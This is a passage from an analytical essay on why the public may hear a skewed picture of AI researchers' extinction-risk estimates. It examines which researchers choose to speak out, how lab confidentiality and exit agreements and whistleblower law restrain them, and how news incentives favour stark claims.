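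These sceptics have a motive that the formula leaves out. They may think the alarm does harm, for example by bringing in bad laws, scaring students away from a useful field or distracting people from the damage that AI already does. Their reason to speak gets stronger as the pessimists gain influence. Pope, for example, had little reason to rebut Yudkowsky until Yudkowsky had readers. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and regards the debate as a minor nuisance has neither the pessimists' motive nor the sceptics', so the quietest researchers may be those near the middle.

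Such a pattern could make researchers seem split into two camps even if the average estimate the public heard was roughly right. Take the invented field of 1,000 researchers again, who put the risk at 2%, 10%, 25% or 70%. Suppose those at 2% and 70% are four times as likely to be heard as the rest. The mean among visible speakers is then 15.7%, close to the true mean of 15.8%. But the two extreme groups, which make up half of the field, supply 80% of the speakers, and the median falls from 10% to 2%.

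In practice, sceptics probably don't fully offset the pessimists. Only a few of the many researchers with low estimates of extinction risk care enough to argue about them, and people who fear extinction start much of the public debate about it.

Very worried researchers who stay in technical work are a different kind of counter-example. MIRI was one for most of its history, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, is another. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over its conduct (Fortune, 2026), Hubinger replied to him, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" (quoted in The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*). Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. He kept working there, presumably because he thought his research might help to produce one.

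A reader of MIRI's 2024 update defended the same choice. He thought someone might solve the technical problem within ten years, because perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches, and many of them shared the same assumptions. He and Yudkowsky could agree completely on how bad it would be to leave the problem unsolved and still disagree about whether to work on it.

Hubinger's reply also shows that a researcher can speak publicly without giving up research. A social media post takes a few minutes, so even a researcher who would never become a campaigner can write one. The formula describes the decision to make advocacy a career. For an occasional post or interview, reputation and the employer's reaction matter more than the little time lost.

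### How strong the tilt is likely to be

Urgency probably has a strong effect on who becomes a full-time campaigner. Giving up a research career to warn of extinction makes sense mainly for people who think extinction is fairly likely and doubt that research will prevent it in time. MIRI's leaders publicly held both views. Among researchers who keep their jobs and speak out occasionally, the effect is probably much weaker, and the fear of sounding like a crank could reverse it.

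Urgency could have little effect on most researchers and still greatly raise the average estimate the public hears, because a few campaigners can get a lot of attention. Suppose everyone in the invented field has a 2% chance of being heard, except that ten of the 100 researchers at 70% become campaigners whom the public is certain to hear. Only 1% of the field has changed its behaviour, but the mean among speakers rises from 15.8% to about 34%. If the other 90 researchers at 70% then become half as likely to be heard, because they fear for their reputations, the mean falls only to about 32%. So even if Bensinger is right that most pessimists are reluctant to speak, the public could still hear far too much pessimism.

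The size of the tilt also depends on the comparison group. It is probably largest when people take campaigners to represent AI researchers in general, most of whom have low risk estimates and no strong reason to discuss them. Safety researchers are more worried, so the gap between them and the campaigners is smaller, though it probably still exists. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues wrote in 2022 that most people working full time on alignment had far lower risk estimates than he did.

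## Judging how far employers keep lab researchers quiet

Many of the worried researchers who stay in technical work have jobs at frontier labs, which can limit what they say. Companies wrote most of these limits to protect trade secrets or their reputations, though critics sometimes describe them as a gag on anyone who fears extinction. A researcher can often state a risk estimate without breaking any of them.

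### What each restraint forbids

| Restraint | What it forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Revealing private facts about the company, such as how an unreleased model behaves | Opinions, and facts that are already public |
| Non-disparagement agreement | Criticising the company, even truthfully | Opinions about AI that do not criticise the company |
| Permission for interviews | Speaking to journalists or podcasts as an employee without approval | Private conversation and, usually, personal posts online |
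| Company edits to podcasts | Broadcasting remarks that the company wants cut | Whatever the company leaves in |
| "Personal capacity" disclaimer | Appearing to speak for the company | Any opinion that the speaker labels as their own |
| Equity that can be lost | Nothing by itself, but it makes breaking another rule very expensive | Anything the other rules allow |
| Limits around a share offering | Public statements that might influence investors before or during the sale | The same statements once the limits end |

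A rule against disclosing secrets is different from a rule against stating an opinion on extinction. A lab researcher who says "I put the risk of extinction at 20%" reveals no secret and criticises no company. If they describe a failed safety test that the lab has not published, they break a confidentiality agreement. If they call their employer too careless to build AI, they reveal no secret but may break a non-disparagement agreement.

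Labs can hardly treat the first statement as disloyal, because in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

The three kinds of statement can be hard to separate in practice. A researcher whose risk estimate rose after they saw an unreleased model may give the new number but not the reason, which makes the number less convincing. And a researcher at a lab who says that no company is ready to build superintelligence is also criticising their own employer.

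Safety researchers disagree about how much confidentiality agreements suppress. In one discussion, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, said he had signed at least three with OpenAI, for a month's work, an event and a talk. He considered them reasonable because they covered only what he learned through those visits. Another participant replied that full-time staff seemed to sign much broader agreements. People who were unsure what their agreements covered tended to say almost nothing about the company.

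US securities law restricts what a company can say publicly while it prepares to sell shares, to stop it from talking up the price outside the official prospectus. Cautious lawyers may tell all staff to avoid interviews, even though a researcher's opinion on extinction is not an attempt to sell shares. Such a rule is temporary and silences enthusiasts as well as pessimists.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

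OpenAI (2024) combined several of these restraints in a letter and contract it gave to a departing employee. The employee had 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned. They received no extra money for signing.

By signing, the employee gave up legal claims against OpenAI, including claims about whistleblowing. They promised, with no end date, not to disparage the company to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". They had to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and close family. If they broke the agreement, OpenAI could sue for damages and take back the equity. They could still give information to government agencies.

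Confidentiality agreements are common at technology companies, but a California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called the threat to equity "egregious and unusual". Parts of the agreement might not have held up in court, but a former employee would have had to risk their savings to find out. IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he's embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024) notes that the US labour board had severely restricted non-disparagement terms in severance agreements the year before, though its decision did not cover supervisors.

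The non-disparagement promise covered only criticism of OpenAI, so someone who had signed could still say on television that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The secrecy clause may have misled the public more, because listeners who heard a former employee say nothing bad about OpenAI couldn't know that the person had promised not to.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, refused to sign when he left in April 2024. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Exodus*, he quit because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity at stake at about $2 million, which he estimated was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

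Kokotajlo explained online that he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI. He did not yet know what he would say, and media attention scared him a little. He had risked the money only for the right to criticise the company, and still could not reveal its secrets because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied.

The news site Vox published the terms in mid-May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied in a post that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post, in which he also said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then found his signature on the 2023 papers that set up the company's equity arrangements and contained similar powers. The signature shows that he approved the papers, but it does not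 prove that he knew about the powers, because executives sign long documents they have not read closely.

OpenAI backed down within a week of the first story. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company wrote to former staff on 23 May and promised not to cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it, except those whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them. Jason Kwon, the executive who apologised for the distress, was named as general counsel on the exit letter.

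Some people criticised OpenAI before the change. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its long-term safety team, publicly questioned the company's commitment to that work when he resigned in May, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) notes. But William Saunders, who had been on the same team, answered "no comment" when people asked why he had resigned in February. In June, after the change, he signed a public letter about the dangers of AI.

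### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former lab employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault. Ordinary whistleblower law offered little help because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them involved legal conduct.

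They asked the labs for four promises:

- to stop using or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and not to retaliate through people's equity
- to set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

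The requests mostly concern criticism of the labs and information that only insiders have. The signatories listed human extinction among the risks and did not complain that their employers had forbidden them to mention it.

The signatures are better evidence of fear. Six of the eight former employees gave their names, but only one of the five current lab employees did, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The other four, all at OpenAI, stayed anonymous, less than two weeks after the company had apologised for its exit agreements. Four people are too few to show how most staff felt, but these four were willing to sign a protest letter and still thought it unsafe to be identified.

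Former staff have spoken more freely since then. In April 2025, twelve of them asked a federal judge for permission to comment on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Fortune, they accused the company in their brief of abandoning its non-profit mission. Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, who had both signed the 2024 letter, also signed an open letter on the subject. Their criticism was about OpenAI's conduct and structure, which the old exit agreements had covered.

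### Why Hinton left Google

Geoffrey Hinton is the best-known case of someone leaving a company to speak freely. He left Google in 2023, aged 75, after a decade there. When *The New York Times* first reported his departure that May, he objected to the suggestion that he had left to criticise Google. He wrote that he had left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, and that Google had acted very responsibly.

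He has since said he was ready to retire anyway and chose the date so he could speak freely at a conference. By his account, Google had encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety. But he thought people at a big company censor themselves because it feels wrong to say things that would damage it.

On this account, Hinton restrained himself out of loyalty to Google, not because Google silenced him, and no contract reform would change that. Few researchers could have left to speak freely as he did, because most are far from retirement and would get much less attention after leaving.

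### The 2025 debate over speaking out

In September 2025, Buteau and Bagiński posted *Safety researchers should take a public stance* on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers write. They argued that many people join labs to make AI safer, consider the race between the labs unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban on AGI. They urged these people to say so publicly and to press their employers to let colleagues do the same.

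Bagiński and Buteau also wanted other safety researchers to praise those who join a lab and speak out, and to distrust the motives of those who join and stay quiet. They argued that silence makes it easier for people to hide that they joined for other reasons, and for the job to change a person's values.

Several lab employees replied, and their views varied widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI repeated what he had often said in public, that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe is really bad and that he wished people could coordinate to avoid it. Another OpenAI employee, who worked on making models more capable, called dangerous superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity, but thought the odds of disaster in the next few decades were tiny and opposed a pause.

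An Anthropic employee whose work included capabilities commented that the world's approach to AI was "incredibly reckless" and that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement. The employee regularly said such things at work and found that there was little social penalty, but did not expect the same to be true at other labs. The employee also thought lab staff were generally too guarded in public.

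Nanda, the only current employee to sign the 2024 letter by name, declined the essay's request. He considered a ban politically unrealistic and did not think that every current approach to safety was doomed. He pointed out that a silent researcher might disagree with the proposed message. He also thought that a public call for a ban would either go unnoticed or reduce his influence inside Google DeepMind. His silence therefore came partly from disagreement and partly from what he expected to happen if he spoke out.

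He then described how he thought large companies handle the media. A company lets employees give interviews if it trusts them not to say anything that could become an alarming headline about a safety researcher's fears. Researchers can get some points across in jargon, for instance by saying "self exfiltration" instead of saying that an AI might escape the data centre. Communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast, and hosts tend to agree because they want to interview other people from the company.

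Nanda thought an employee who causes trouble will probably lose permission to give interviews. He thought firing was likely only for someone who repeatedly defied instructions on prominent podcasts, and he was not sure of that. He considered an unapproved interview a much bigger problem than a provocative social media post. He was describing big companies in general rather than quoting a written policy, but he leads a research team at one and gives interviews himself.

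Nanda also said audiences should assume that anyone who represents a large company in public is not fully speaking their mind. He was sorry that viewers of his own recent interview with 80,000 Hours might draw the wrong conclusions from it.

In that interview, he refused to give his risk estimate, for reasons unrelated to his employer. He said that people rely too heavily on numbers from prominent researchers, whose skill in one area does not make them good forecasters. He also wanted DeepMind's safety team to call out scaremongering, because decision-makers would otherwise stop listening when something truly worrying happened. A lab researcher may therefore be missing from a list of risk estimates by choice.

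Nate Soares replied to him on LessWrong that he did not expect researchers to spend whole interviews attacking the industry. But he thought those who believe the situation is crazy and that stopping would be better should at least say so in passing. If a lab would withdraw permission over such a remark, he thought its researchers were helping to make a reckless race look responsible, and might do more good by resigning and saying why.

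Nanda thought Soares was reading too much into ordinary bureaucracy, because the staff who approve interviews are there to protect the company's image and their caution is weak evidence of how its leaders would treat a serious safety problem. Soares accepted that big companies are often inconsistent, and saw that as a reason for researchers to challenge the rule and find out what the leaders would decide.

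They disagreed less about the numbers. Nanda said he would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, would publicly ask for everyone to be shut down. Soares agreed that 50 might be hard to reach, but thought that even 12 respected people at one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say. Neither estimated how many people privately agreed with the message.

### What whistleblower law protects

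California has partly answered the complaint that whistleblower law does not cover dangers that break no law. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger involves no crime. A catastrophic risk here means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

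The protection also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who works only on making models more capable may fall outside it. Those who qualify can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law does not give the same protection to employees who go to a newspaper.

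SB 53 therefore meets some of the demands of the "Right to Warn" letter, but not the demand for freedom to criticise in public. It also protects only reports of information, not opinions. An engineer who tells the attorney general about a dangerous flaw in a model may qualify, but the law doesn't protect one whose company objects to them saying on a podcast that AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone, because that isn't a report to an authority.

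A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would extend protection across the country to people who report security vulnerabilities, violations of law or serious dangers from AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, but Congress did not pass it that year. The bill does not address general opinions about the future.

Older laws give opinions some protection. US labour law lets many employees act together over their working conditions, and OpenAI's exit agreement made an exception for that right. California also bars employers from controlling their workers' political activities. That rule might protect a researcher who campaigns for an AI treaty, but it is less clear how far it would protect a campaign against the employer's own business. The free-speech clause of the US Constitution restrains the government, so it does not stop a private company from disciplining its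 staff.

### Which way the silence tilts the picture

Keeping lab staff quiet raises the average risk estimate the public hears only if the staff who would otherwise speak are less worried than the speakers outside the labs. They probably are, because the outside speakers include full-time campaigners such as Yudkowsky. Lab staff could lower the average without being optimists, since even a researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, which would sound alarming to most people, would bring it down.

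Nanda's account of media permission suggests the opposite. If companies choose spokespeople whom they trust to avoid frightening headlines, the lab researchers whom the public hears will seem calmer than their colleagues, some because they are calmer and others because they are softening their views. Someone who listened only to approved interviews with lab staff would probably underestimate how worried they are as a group.

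Moderates may still find it hard to give a number. Safety researchers consider a 5% risk of extinction low, but a company would get bad headlines if its own scientist said its product had that chance of killing everyone. A company that wants to avoid such headlines has reason to discourage almost any estimate that is not close to zero. Chief executives have more freedom because they set the company's message, which may be why Dario Amodei's risk estimate is much better known than those of most researchers at Anthropic.

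The effect of lab researchers' silence also depends on the subject. It probably makes the public impression of extinction risk somewhat too pessimistic, because it keeps many people with lower estimates than the campaigners' out of the debate. It probably also makes the labs appear more responsible than they are, because contracts and loyalty discourage criticism of an employer much more than they discourage praise.

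### Who leaves, who stays and who never joins

Former employees are the public's main source of blunt talk about the labs, but they did not leave at random. Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* in June 2024 that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. That August, he said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on long-term risks had left within several months. Those who remained could easily have had different views from the original team.

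A few protest resignations can shift the public average a lot. In the invented field of 1,000 researchers, if labs employ half of each group and keep all their staff quiet, the mean among visible speakers is 46%. If ten of the 50 lab researchers at 70% then resign in protest and the press covers all of them, the mean among speakers rises to about 53%, while the mean among the remaining lab staff falls from 15.8% to 14.7%. If ten randomly chosen staff left and spoke instead, the mean among speakers would fall from 46% to about 37%.

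But resignations reflect more than risk estimates. Kokotajlo left because he lost trust in OpenAI, and a colleague who was just as afraid but still trusted its leaders would have had less reason to go. Hubinger, for example, stayed at Anthropic when Coxon resigned, though he was at least as afraid of extinction as many who leave. Others leave for a better job or a quieter life and rarely make the news.

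Some pessimists never join a lab. The forum post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that looking serious about safety helps labs recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell products. Anyone who accepts that argument will work elsewhere or campaign against the labs. Nanda, arguing from the opposite side, also saw little reason for people to work at a lab if they think a ban is the most important thing to push for. He thought people who prefer gradual improvements may need to protect their influence inside.

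Many researchers do not sort themselves this way. Gao and the capabilities researcher at Anthropic both stayed in their jobs while calling the race dangerous, and many safety researchers join labs because they fear what the companies might build without them. If most researchers did sort themselves this way, people who favour a ban would be free to campaign for it, and many of those under company rules would not want to. Employers would then be less responsible for the absence of lab staff from the campaign than they seem.

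Working at a lab may also change what people believe. Gao has warned that safety researchers at labs face strong incentives to do commercially useful work and to avoid thinking too hard about how a method that works now might later fail. He thought typical lab employees often underestimate both how fast AI will progress and how badly attempts to control it can go wrong. He also thought LessWrong distorts people's views in roughly the opposite direction, and recommended spending time in both places. If he is right, lifting every restraint on what lab staff say would let the public hear what they believe, but some of them would have been more worried if they had worked elsewhere.

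## Judging how far news demand favours stark claims

A researcher who wants to speak, and whose employer allows it, still needs someone to quote them. Reporters, editors and producers need to hold an audience's attention, so they have reason to prefer a striking answer to a careful one. But striking answers aren't always pessimistic, and the best studies of what news outlets reward are about subjects other than AI.

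### How a researcher becomes a quoted source

A reporter with two hours to write about a new AI model needs an expert who will answer the phone. Campaigners usually will, because talking to the press is part of their job. A safety researcher at a frontier lab may need permission that takes longer than two hours to get. But AI companies have press offices too, so a tight deadline favours executives and approved spokespeople as well as campaigners.

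The expert's answer also has to fit into a sentence or two. "This will probably kill us" fits, and so does "that's science fiction". A researcher who puts the risk at about 10%, but says it depends on regulation, how quickly AI improves and what counts as a catastrophe, needs a paragraph. The reporter may call someone else, or print the number without the conditions, which would turn an estimate like Marcus Williams's 70% into a flat prediction.

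Broadcasters face the same choice. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), the psychologist imagines a producer choosing between two experts on Saudi Arabia. One confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup within a couple of years. The other weighs the sources of instability against the forces that hold the country together, and concludes that things will probably stay as they are. Tetlock thinks the producer would obviously book the first.

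An expert who predicts a coup is both more certain and more alarming than one who says a coup might happen. With AI risk, the more alarming estimate is often the less certain one. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 50% is as unsure as anyone can be about a yes-or-no question, yet "a coin flip for humanity" makes a good headline. Someone who puts it at 0.1% is almost certain that extinction won't happen, but offers less of a story. Even a fairly low estimate can make news when the outcome is everyone's death, as when CBS News put an Anthropic researcher's "more than 10%" in a headline. People lose out on coverage if they won't give a number, or if their number is close to zero and they have no quarrel with anyone famous.

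Reporters also go back to people they have seen quoted before. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, describe an earlier study of 30 years of American and British coverage, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. That study also found that coverage favoured industry experts over academics. In another sample they describe, one journalist wrote more than 200 of 3,098 articles, so his contacts could have influenced a noticeable share of the coverage. Returning to familiar names does not in itself favour pessimists or optimists, since it also keeps sceptics such as LeCun in the news.

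Some people start speaking publicly about AI risk after reading about it. John Sherman, who had spent decades in television and video production, came across Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME* and now runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. But speakers can also lose a platform by using stark language. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to run its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording.

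Editors then decide which stories to run and how prominently. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a review of incentives in psychology and the media, reports that negative, large-scale and unexpected events get the most prominent coverage. A first warning of extinction from a company insider is all three. The twentieth such warning is no longer unexpected, so the next speaker may need a higher estimate of the risk, a more senior job or a resignation to get the same space. A researcher who still thinks the risk is low has no event to offer except a reply to someone else's warning.

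### What readers click on

The best evidence on readers comes from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) filtered records of 22,743 of these experiments down to 12,448, with about 53,700 headlines and 2.8 million clicks. They counted the positive and negative words in each headline using a standard sentiment dictionary. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

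The competing headlines led to the same story, so the difference in clicks came from the wording. The effect is small, however. On average, visitors clicked on 1.39% of the headlines they saw, so one more negative word would earn about three extra clicks for every 10,000 times the headline appeared. That may matter to an editor with millions of readers, but it is a weak reason to choose one expert over another.

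The results for particular emotions give even less support to the idea that people click on warnings of extinction from AI because they are frightening. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words associated with fear would attract clicks, but headlines with more of them got slightly fewer. Sad words did attract clicks, but extinction warnings rely much more on fear than on sadness. Angry words had no clear effect.

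Frightening stories may still spread through sharing. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger matter more when people decide what to share than what to click, because sharing, unlike clicking, is public. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports a similar pattern, though "negative" covers much more than fear.

The Upworthy data are also old and unusual. *When curiosity gaps backfire* dates the experiments to between January 2013 and April 2015, and describes Upworthy as widely known for clickbait. Upworthy also promoted itself as a source of positive news, so its readers may not have been typical. The experiments compared headlines rather than experts. An editor who applied the results would put a darker headline on the same interview, which would make the researcher sound more pessimistic without changing who gets interviewed.

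*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct test, using messages about AI to compare the potential of several themes to mobilise 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children did best, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The team also found that searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low, even after well-publicised open letters, while searches about AI regulation jumped in August 2025 alongside news of suicides linked to chatbots.

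Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy and policy and were arguing for campaigns about everyday harms, so the result suited them. Mobilising people is also different from getting them to read an article, since someone might enjoy a story about the end of the world and do nothing about it. Still, if the public were very interested in warnings of extinction, the theme should not have come last everywhere. An editor who followed these preferences would run more stories about children and chatbots and need fewer quotes from people with high risk estimates.

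### Climate scientists and contrarians

Climate change is the best-studied case of news outlets giving a minority of experts too much attention. Petersen and colleagues compared press mentions of 386 highly cited climate scientists with those of 386 contrarians, people who publicly dispute the scientific consensus. Contrarians appeared in 49% more articles, the result people usually repeat, but the gap depends heavily on which people and outlets the comparison includes.

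| People compared | Outlets | Articles featuring contrarians | Articles featuring scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 386 in each group | All sources | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| All 386 in each group | 30 mainstream outlets | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| 224 in each group with scientific publications | All sources | 16,670 | 15,896 |
| 224 in each group with scientific publications | 30 mainstream outlets | 1,619 | 2,235 |

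Most of the contrarians' lead in coverage came from blogs and smaller websites, and from contrarians who were not scientists. Among published researchers in mainstream outlets, the climate scientists were ahead by 38%. The contrarians still got a lot of coverage for their scientific standing, because the 224 with publications had written only about a quarter as many papers as the scientists.

The comparison can't show that disagreeing with the consensus attracts journalists. Petersen's team took many of the contrarians from lists of conference speakers and of people known for spreading doubt, so it partly selected them for being public figures, while it selected the scientists for their citations. In the *Addendum*, the team says it did not aim to measure how being a contrarian affects visibility, and that simply showing one group to be more visible would be "tautological" given how it chose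 the groups.

For AI, which side the coverage favoured in the climate example matters more than how strongly it did so. Climate contrarians mostly say the danger is small or unreal, so when journalists quote them for balance, the public hears a calmer message than most climate scientists would give. Journalists' liking for a dissenting voice therefore helps whichever side is in the minority, which is not always the pessimists.

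AI also lacks a consensus like the one on climate, where a few percent of researchers dissent in surveys. AI researchers disagree so widely about the risk that a reporter who quotes two opposing experts is reporting a real dispute. The difference between types of outlet probably carries over better from climate to AI. People with little standing among researchers can find large audiences on blogs and podcasts, so someone who gets their AI news there may hear a different mix of views than a newspaper reader does.

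### Famous experts and their forecasts

Tetlock's research is the usual source for the claim that the media reward overconfidence. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), he promised anonymity to some 280 economists, political scientists, journalists and other experts and collected about 28,000 predictions from them. On average, the experts did only slightly better than random guessing. The less accurate ones, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, tended to apply one big idea to everything and were far more likely to call an outcome "certain" or "impossible". The more accurate ones, whom he called foxes, drew on many ideas and changed their minds more easily.

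People often summarise the finding on fame too strongly. A summary from Marquette Law School describes fame as the only consistent predictor of accuracy, with famous experts doing worse. Cato Unbound's essay, which Tetlock co-wrote, instead says that style of thinking was what separated good forecasters from bad ones. *Expert political judgment* (Tetlock, 2006) reports modest correlations between style of thinking and both overconfidence and fame. Experts who balanced arguments tended to be less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28). A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in fame, so plenty of balanced experts must have been well known.

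Tetlock also warned that the influence probably runs both ways, with journalists seeking out overconfident experts and those experts seeking out journalists. His data therefore can't separate what news outlets want from who is willing to speak, and any list of famous AI pessimists has the same problem.

Tetlock's result in *The problem with punditry* is about confidence rather than pessimism. He compares "boomsters", who predicted big improvements in politics and markets, with "doomsters", who predicted big declines. Boomsters gave their rosy scenarios a 65% probability, and 15% came true. Doomsters gave their bleak scenarios a 70% probability, and 12% came true. He thought the media gave both groups lavish attention and neglected their humbler colleagues.

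Two well-known AI researchers hold opposite views with confidence. Yampolskiy is almost certain that AI will lead to disaster, and LeCun is almost certain that it won't. But Hinton, who is at least as well known as either, is much less sure. A Nobel Prize and a career at Google can make a hesitant expert newsworthy, so experts can become famous without making confident claims.

Tetlock's work also doesn't show that the famous pessimists are wrong about AI. He could score predictions about elections and economic growth within a few years, but nobody would be left to score a forecast of extinction that came true. In WNYC Studios' *The guessing game*, Tetlock says that hedgehogs would make up a disproportionate share of the experts behind the most far-sighted predictions of the past 50 years, even though their average record is worse.

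### What the coverage of AI looks like

For most of AI's history, press coverage of it was fairly positive. Ryazanov and colleagues report that most earlier studies found the overall framing positive. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes an analysis of *The New York Times* from 1986 to 2016 in which coverage shifted from largely optimistic to more critical.

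ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought a sharper change. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published by 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites in the six months before the release and the six months after. The monthly number of articles rose from 132 to 842. The share with language about danger or risk rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and words such as "warn" became about three times as common. References to leaders and to people making statements also increased, which suggests journalists were quoting executives, politicians and experts more often.

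Two team members then read 400 sentences containing danger language. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of them before the release and about two-thirds afterwards. Much of the increase came from specific problems such as fraud and cheating. But broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31% of the sentences, and warnings about extinction would often fall into that group. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article and Hinton's departure from Google both came in the second period, so part of the change may reflect what researchers had started to say rather than what editors preferred.

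More recent evidence suggests that AI coverage is less gloomy than the rest of the news. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to classify 8,924 articles about AI from 12 news organisations, published between January 2022 and September 2024. In North America, 33.1% of the AI articles were negative, compared with 40.8% of a sample of articles that were mainly about other subjects but mentioned AI or matched the search by accident. In China, India and the Middle East, at most 14.7% of AI articles were negative.

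North American articles about AI were also about 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson. The gap shrank to 5 points after Piper and Pearman adjusted for the more negative tone of North American articles, so most of the negativity that American readers notice in AI stories may be typical of American news in general. AI articles that touched on healthcare, finance or computer chips were mostly positive, and those about politics were the most negative.

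Negative articles about AI can cover harms other than extinction. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) sorted the harms described in 31,252 articles from six countries into standard categories. Socioeconomic and environmental risks came up most often. In the United States, left-leaning outlets concentrated on those risks, while right-leaning outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious users. The sample left out articles behind paywalls, so the findings apply better to free news than to papers such as *The New York Times*.

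These studies measure the tone and subject of articles, not the risk estimates of the people quoted. An article about AI-written scams counts as negative even if everyone in it thinks extinction is absurd, and an admiring profile of Hinton might count as positive. The studies make it hard to argue that news outlets generally favour stories about AI doom, but they can't rule out that reporters mostly interview pessimists for the smaller number of articles about extinction.

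### Whether both extremes gain

If news outlets reward stark claims of every kind, they should also amplify promises of abundance and flat denials of risk. Tetlock's account, which includes both boomsters and doomsters, supports this objection, as do the views of some AI researchers. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 5.1% of researchers named hype as their greatest worry, a larger share than named existential risk. One respondent complained that people either overhype AI or treat it as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie".

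Promises of abundance don't cancel out warnings of extinction, because they are about a different question. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk talk up what AI could achieve, and both have also given risk estimates of at least 10%. Both the promises and the warnings assume that AI will become extremely powerful. Coverage that amplifies them leaves out researchers who expect AI to be useful, limited and fairly slow to change the world. Such coverage could easily convince the public that experts expect superintelligence soon, whatever its effect on the average risk estimate.

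Flat denials pull the average down, but how far depends on how journalists choose whom to cover. In the hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, giving extra attention to both ends left the average almost unchanged, because those at 2% far outnumbered those at 70%. But a producer who wants a debate books one guest from each side. The audience then hears 70% and 2% equally often, for an average of 36%, more than twice the true 15.8%. Even if such pairs got only half of the coverage and researchers picked at random got the rest, the average would be about 26%.

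So a journalist who doesn't prefer stark claims can still make the field sound too pessimistic by trying to be fair. How often this happens with AI is unknown. In the climate coverage, Petersen and colleagues found that at most of the six outlets they examined closely, only about 7% of articles featured scientists and contrarians together, though they considered this a minimum. Editors can also balance an interview by running another the following week.

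The objection is therefore right that demand for stark claims reduces coverage of moderate views, and the evidence for this is better than the evidence that news outlets prefer pessimists as such. Pessimists may still gain more from this demand than optimists do, because they are a minority whose view gets equal time in a two-sided debate, and because extinction is alarming even at a low probability.

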